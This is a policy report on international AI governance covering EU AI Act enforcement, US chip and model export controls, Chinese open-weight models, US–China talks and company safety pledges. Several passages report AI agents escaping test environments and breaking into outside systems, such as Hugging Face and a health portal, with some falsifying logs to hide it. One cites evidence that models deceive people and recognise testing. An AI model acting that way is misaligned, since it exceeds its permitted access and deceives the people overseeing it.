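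The INF Treaty and the two START agreements are better precedents for mutual restraint between leading powers, but China was not a party to any of them. The last binding transparency rules for American and Russian strategic nuclear forces ended when New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). The United States and China both accept OPCW inspectors in their private chemical plants, but they agreed to this for weapons that neither government considered essential to its security.

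## National AI laws and export controls that reach abroad

No treaty provides for inspections of AI laboratories, so states that want to influence foreign developers have had to act alone. The European Union relies mainly on setting rules for developers that want to reach its customers, while the United States relies mainly on controlling chip exports.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, began to apply in August 2025. They cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer based outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative there.

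The EU AI Act requires every developer to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

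The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a developer to reduce a risk, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, even if it earned little of that in Europe. A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

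The Commission has few people to do this work. Its new enforcement team had 38 members, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X and xAI business, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

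In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In another set, the office asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release.

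Accidents during testing presented a harder case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. In October, the AI Office asked both companies to explain the incidents.

The Act exempts much research and testing done before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers doubted that it covered these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This is a form of the effects principle, and the companies could challenge it in court. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) points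 to a second basis for applying the Act, which is that developers of the riskiest models must also assess risks that arise during development.

Both companies had replied by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. It had not imposed a penalty. A fine could bring American retaliation. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price". European governments gave way to similar pressure over the minimum tax.

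### How developers respond to European rules

A developer can apply a European rule to its products everywhere, apply it only in Europe, or keep a product out of Europe. Legal scholars call the first response the Brussels effect. It is most likely when separate versions would be expensive. A company trains a model once, so a safety test done for the EU also covers customers in Japan. Privacy settings and labels are easier to vary by country.

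Older disputes over data protection produced the other two responses. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country. OpenAI restored it about a month later with an age check for Italian users and a form that let people in the EU object to the use of their data for training. Meta refused to license some of its open-weight Llama models to companies based in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

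Evidence of a worldwide change is weaker. The best candidates for such a change are the safety frameworks in which developers describe how they test for dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published theirs before the EU completed its code, and a Californian law passed in 2025 called for similar documents. The EU's Act may make it harder for these companies to abandon their frameworks, though this effect would be hard to observe.

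### Power over the companies that use AI

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that states without frontier developers have more power than they use. Such a state may struggle to punish a developer in California, but it can, without foreign help, fine the hospitals, banks and software firms on its own territory that adapt the developer's model. Because there are many of these firms, they are less likely than a few giant companies to unite against enforcement. A firm that obeys the law also has a reason to report a competitor that does not.

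Hacker and colleagues accept that this power does not easily extend to developers themselves. They suggest that states form coalitions in international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. The AI Act presumes that a company complies if it follows recognised European standards, so states that help shape a technical standard can gain influence over any developer that wants European customers.

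Their argument is strongest for harm that occurs where someone uses AI, such as a biased system for choosing job applicants. A state can forbid that use no matter who made the model. It has much less power over the training of a dangerous model abroad.

### How the United States controls chips made abroad

Governments can influence training itself through the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type. South Korean companies supply much of the memory. A developer that cannot buy from these suppliers has few good alternatives. China still cannot make frontier AI chips at the scale or quality it needs, according to the U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

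In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls also covered some goods that foreign companies made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*. Lawyers call this provision the foreign direct product rule, and the US government expanded it in December 2024.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it. Even if the chip never enters the United States, US law can treat it as a product of American technology and require a licence to ship it to China, because TSMC's factory uses American tools. The US government cannot enforce that rule inside Taiwan, but it can cut TSMC off from American equipment and customers, and TSMC would lose far more from that than from refusing one order.

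The United States tried something similar in 1982 with oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union, and its allies resisted. In 2023, by contrast, Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own export controls, which made it harder for Chinese chipmakers to replace American machines with Japanese or Dutch ones.

The United States has claimed authority over chips from China's leading designer, Huawei. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, warned that anyone, of any nationality, who used certain Huawei Ascend chips without permission might be breaking American law. It presumed that the chips had been made without a required US licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). A bank or cloud company with American business has much more reason to worry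 about that warning than a Chinese developer that uses the chips at home with its government's support.

### Licensed sales, smuggling and rented chips

The United States has also loosened its controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell China some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits sales of a chip to China and Macau to half the number that its maker ships to users in the United States. Buyers must also check who uses the chips remotely.

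Such a licence is a market-access condition, because the buyer receives the chips only if it accepts certain rules. At present the rules protect American supply and keep the chips from prohibited users. The US government could also require buyers to test their models for safety, but a Chinese developer would accept this only if it valued the chips more than the freedom it gave up. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but the sales also help those companies catch up.

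Smugglers also supply chips to China, though nobody knows how many. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had arrived illegally the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because officials quickly lose track of chips after a sale, a problem that has led to proposals for tracking devices.

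Chinese companies could also rent chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres multiplied in Malaysia and its neighbours, partly to serve Chinese customers who could not legally import the chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this trade.

A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip capacity. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of these chips, a small fraction of what a frontier training run uses. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres.

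The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre installed years ago if the owner later rents them to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Separately, most companies without an American parent will need a licence to receive covered chips in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

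The new rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau previously advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and supported a bill to give it more authority. The bureau now maintains that a 2023 rule already banned such rentals. Even if the new rule survives in court, its success will depend on data centre operators abroad identifying who is behind each account.

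### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The company responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

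The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company supported letting the government block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law. This is Anthropic's side of the dispute. Its relations with the government had already broken down over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

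The brief suspension showed that a home state can act much faster than a foreign regulator. The EU spent months asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information, while the US government needed only one letter to cut off two models for users everywhere, including Europeans, whose governments had no say. The order worked because the models ran on computers Anthropic controlled. Foreign customers who fear another such order have a reason to choose models they can run themselves.

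### Why open-weight models escape

A government that bars a closed model from its market can order the developer to block local customers. But people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even after the developer leaves the market. The AI Act covers models that developers give away, so a Chinese company that releases one in Europe has legal duties there. The Commission could fine that company or order a recall, but neither would delete the copies people had already downloaded.

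The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China concluded in a joint report in November that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to trace. A company can download such a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Anysphere, for example, built the coding model in its Cursor software on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese models.

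Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. Uren noted in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) that American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. In August, 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure may overstate their share of all AI use, since many customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it also leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines.

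The United States has placed the AI developer Z.ai on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. The listing limits what Z.ai can buy, but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. According to the report, anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Governments can still regulate the local companies that host or use open models, as Hacker and colleagues would expect. In October the United States banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, and the House report recommends barring all Chinese models from federal systems and contracts. Political pressure may have some effect even without a law. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. But Cursor's owner,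 SpaceX, develops rival models and would also have a commercial reason to phase out the Chinese ones.

The report comes from Republican committee chairs who want American companies to stop relying on China. It has stronger evidence that companies use Chinese models than that the models cause harm. Uren finds it vague about the models' security risks and notes that DoorDash already treats their outputs as untrusted. He supports its proposal for a competitive American open-weight model, which would reduce dependence on China. Other governments would find such a model just as hard to recall.

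### What the United States would lose by slowing down alone

Even if the United States cannot control Chinese developers, it could restrain its own. The common objection, as in Amodei's warning, is that China would then take the lead. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, argued that Chinese developers depend on following American ones more than this objection assumes. It estimated that China was about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American ones.

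The smaller figure is close to Epoch AI's measured average of seven months. The larger one starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

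ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is larger. A company that waits can buy training data more cheaply, copy proven methods and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", the term for cycling close behind another rider to avoid the wind.

The United States could slow down by limiting the compute its developers may use. Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so halving their compute would reduce progress by much less than half. The table extends ChinaTalk's figures, assuming that each doubling of the American compute advantage lengthens the lead by the same amount. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so dividing the lead it adds by four gives 3.25 months per doubling.

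| American compute advantage | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting always recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |

If American compute were halved, the United States would still lead, whether building on the leader's work saves followers a fixed number of months or closes a share of the gap. If compute were cut by three-quarters, the result would depend on which of these is true, and there is too little evidence on distillation to tell. ChinaTalk expects limits of this kind to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

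Alternatively, American developers could finish their models on schedule but release them later, after more safety testing. If they waited six extra months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of newer models to learn from, so the gap between released models might hardly change. The delay would not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies. A delay much longer than six months would narrow the gap, because Chinese developers would already have lost most of the benefit of learning from American models, and further waiting would barely slow them.

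Several assumptions could fail. Chinese companies might use compute more efficiently, though ChinaTalk argues that American companies can run more experiments and copy Chinese discoveries. American developers have also started to block distillation, and Anthropic reports early evidence that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If this lasts, China will fall further behind anyway, and delaying releases will set it back less. But it may not last, since resellers offer access through foreign accounts and a coding model's actions remain visible even when the developer hides the model's reasoning.

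The estimate also depends on the chip controls. Licensed H200 sales would reduce the American advantage in compute, and the new limits on renting chips could increase it if other countries' data centres comply.

The lag can also be shorter than average in a dangerous field. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Even if the United States keeps its lead, withholding such a model might gain it only a few months before anyone could download one with similar capabilities.

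## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Governments have negotiated with one another about AI as well as acting alone. By December 2026 they had agreed on a human rights treaty, held four summits and set up two UN bodies, and the United States and China had reached some understandings. The table sorts these by the three meanings of "bind": a legal duty, a consequence for breaking it, and a change in behaviour.

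| Instrument | Legal duty | Cost of a breach | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | On states that ratify it, once it is in force | None set by the treaty | None yet beyond the EU's AI Act |
| Summit declarations | None | Criticism at most | Hard to separate from what companies already planned |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None | None | None known |
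| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None in the published texts | None | None known |
| US–China understanding on military decisions | Unclear, because it is unwritten | None known | Little, since it concerns armed forces |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. States that join must keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

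The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) requires each party to have measures for identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems. Where appropriate, these must include testing systems before their first use and after significant changes. People whose rights are significantly affected by an AI system must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses, but it decides for itself which uses are unacceptable.

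These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration, which it can change at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway has promised to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, so the convention adds little for developers that already have to follow the Act.

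Suppose state A, home of the AI company in the earlier example, joins the convention and chooses other measures. It could publish a voluntary code for its developers and argue that this was enough. If another party disagreed, the two could only try to settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful method they both accept, because the convention provides no court. Each party must set up an independent oversight body at home and, within two years of joining, report on what it has done.

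The exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out that the security exemption depends on the activity, not on who carries it out, so it can cover a private company's work.

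Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore largely not apply to a dangerous model that a developer trained but kept in the laboratory. The parties must exchange useful information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

Some of this looseness was deliberate. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 2020 preparatory study that gave several reasons for a treaty of broad principles: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to accept general ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The negotiators then lowered the level of protection further, partly by deciding to regulate private companies only indirectly. The drafting sessions were confidential,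 and the official records of the plenary sessions do not show which states wanted what.

Stoyanova does not think abstract duties have to be weak. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets human rights law, so the convention's principles could influence its judgments. That would give the principles some force in Europe, but the court has no authority over the United States or China.

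Few governments have firmly committed even to these light duties. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, but this doesn't count towards the three because the EU is not a member state. By late October, 21 states and organisations had signed but only the EU had ratified, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. If all four had arrived in mid-December, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

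The United States signed the convention on the first day, under President Biden, but is not bound by its duties unless it ratifies. President Trump's hostility to global AI rules makes ratification unlikely while he is in office. China, which took no part in the drafting, can join only after the convention enters into force and if every party agrees to invite it. Any party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

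### The AI summits

A separate series of summits has included both the United States and China. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, both joined the EU and 26 other countries in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, more than two dozen governments, not including China, agreed to work on defining the point at which a model's risks become severe. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, gave more attention to economic development and access to AI.

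None of the declarations created a legal duty, but the first summit commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report and now co-chairs a similar effort at the UN.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which proposed a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on how to govern it. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, according to the news agency dpa-AFX (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses what researchers know and don't know about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments, companies, researchers and campaigners compare approaches. Neither can make rules, inspect a company or penalise anyone.

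The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It found rapid progress in reasoning, coding and science, and listed risks including misinformation, privacy violations, cyberattacks and superintelligence that people might struggle to control. It also warned that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva later that month. Bengio told delegates that tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested, dpa-AFX reported. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for any future agreement to put safety first, for developing countries to have access to AI, and for data centres to run entirely on renewable energy by 2030. Such a wide agenda may make it hard to focus on the few companies at the frontier. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May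 2027.

A panel without powers could still make an agreement easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disagreement about the danger can by itself start a race, and governments that trusted the same scientific assessment would be less likely to disagree. But the assessment would have to persuade the US and Chinese governments in particular, and it would do little to help detect a developer secretly breaking an agreement.

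### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China, the two governments with authority over the leading developers, have negotiated separately. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described these as the first talks on AI between the two governments under the Trump administration.

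The first round of the US-China AI dialogue took place in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's state visit. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site udn. Both men also run the trade negotiations between the two countries. Bessent said Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents with national security implications, Slodkowski reported for Reuters.

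Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit in Washington, which ended on 25 September. Each government then published its own account, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts agree on the main points: the two countries have set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, plan to hold the next round in November, and will establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

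The accounts differ over the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, and used that term throughout its account. The Chinese text used "AI".

Neither account includes limits on what a company may build or release. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share its technology. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months. A leader who believes he is that far ahead has less reason to fear that talks will make him lose the race, but also less reason to offer concessions.

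On 10 November Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose more fully, saying it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, neither of which is mentioned in the September texts. Such an exchange could help each government judge the other's safety tests, but it would not oblige any developer to run them.

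### How the channel might work

The United States and China have agreed to create the incident channel, which journalists have compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but there is no public evidence that it works yet. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 21 November, udn reported that they had confirmed the 27th for the next round of the dialogue. It is unclear whether they met that day.

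Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. For the US government to alert Beijing, the company would have to notice the breach and tell US officials, who would have to decide it was serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts and probably hire technical staff to handle them.

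Incidents may also be hard to notice. VOA reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in July's break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal. Triolo thinks unauthorised access like this is likely to trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown.

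An alert system requires much less of the two rivals than a limit on AI development would. In the hospital example, the United States would gain by warning China quickly, because Chinese officials might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. China would have the same reason to warn the United States. Neither would have to give up any of its progress, so this part of an agreement could be self-enforcing.

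A government would have less reason to be honest if an alert exposed a secret project or a weakness the other side could exploit. It might also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US and China can agree to. He sees China as behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. The two countries kept competing during the talks. The new American limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

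### The unwritten understanding on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. An oral promise can be binding under international law if the government meant it to be, but without a text, nobody outside the talks can check what either president promised.

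Bessent described the understanding in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

If a general orders an attack by drones that choose their own targets, the attack satisfies the second version because a person launched it, but it breaks the first because no person took part in choosing the targets. Even the first version requires only that someone be "involved", which could mean a commander who carefully examines a recommendation or one who approves hundreds an hour. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the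 machine's advice unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people.

The understanding has a precedent. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions, including ones that matter in ordinary combat, so it is more ambitious and harder to verify. An inspector who examined a drone after a battle might not be able to tell whether a person had approved each strike.

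Neither the United States nor China appears to be planning to use less AI in war. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Two Senate bills that aim to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces have not passed. Liao said that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its opponents do, and requiring a person to approve each step would slow those decisions.

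Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed more broadly on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He gave no details, and said he would not accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent insisted that keeping people involved in military decisions had nothing to do with competition over AI, in which he said the United States had to stay ahead.

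### What governments want from global rules

Trump's willingness to negotiate with Xi does not extend to the UN. At the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. He wanted the leading countries to share information about new dangers, cooperate on testing and create the conditions for "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology in his own speech, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His administration prefers agreements with individual companies, such as the White House Accord described in the next section.

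The French and Brazilian presidents, Emmanuel Macron and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, both objected to the power of a few companies. Macron wanted each region to have its own computing power and models, and the ability to audit the systems it uses. He called for more international cooperation on AI in defence, space and cybersecurity, but also said that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models. French participation would add another competitor whose consent an agreement would need. Lula accused technology companies of running a race without ethical limits and of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. He said that failing to regulate them would be unforgivable.

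In November, members of the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). The agreement would cover technologies with global consequences for security and society. The resolution does not commit the EU's member states to negotiate such an agreement.

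China's position is harder to establish, partly because Xi did not attend the General Assembly. Trump claimed before the Washington summit that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. At the White House, Xi instead said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

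China has been more open than the United States to a role for the UN. In November its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and the UN's role in it, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. China has also been building its own network of AI partnerships, and in July it announced partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones (Asia Times, 2026). Supporting the UN helps China appeal to such countries. As long as the United States rejects global rules, China can support the UN without having to accept limits on its own developers.

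## What AI companies have promised one another and governments

No government agreement yet limits what a frontier developer may build, so any common restraint depends on what the companies promise. An American and a Chinese company can sign the same promise without waiting for a treaty, but either can drop it. Some promises are too vague to test. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a line in OpenAI's charter that commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project qualified.

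### The White House and Seoul commitments

The eight voluntary commitments on AI that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 were more specific. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

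The companies' average score for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model, was only 17 per cent. This may partly reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to publish their defences. Wang and colleagues also criticise the government's design because the wording was often vague and nobody was assigned to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done.

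At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies made the same commitments later.

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the promises, found that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework. The eight included Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, the only Chinese signatories. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed.

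*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, based partly on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Low scores may be normal in such a young field, but many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

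The Future of Life Institute published more recent grades in its July 2026 AI Safety Index. It gave Anthropic a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns against superintelligence, which may make it a strict grader.

The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. This matters more than the grades, because publishing a framework is easy, while a promise to pause becomes hard to keep just when a company is close to having a powerful new model. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about undemanding treaties applies here too.

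### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control over its frontier models, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. On 3 December the White House announced dates for these controls, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported.

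| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
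| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

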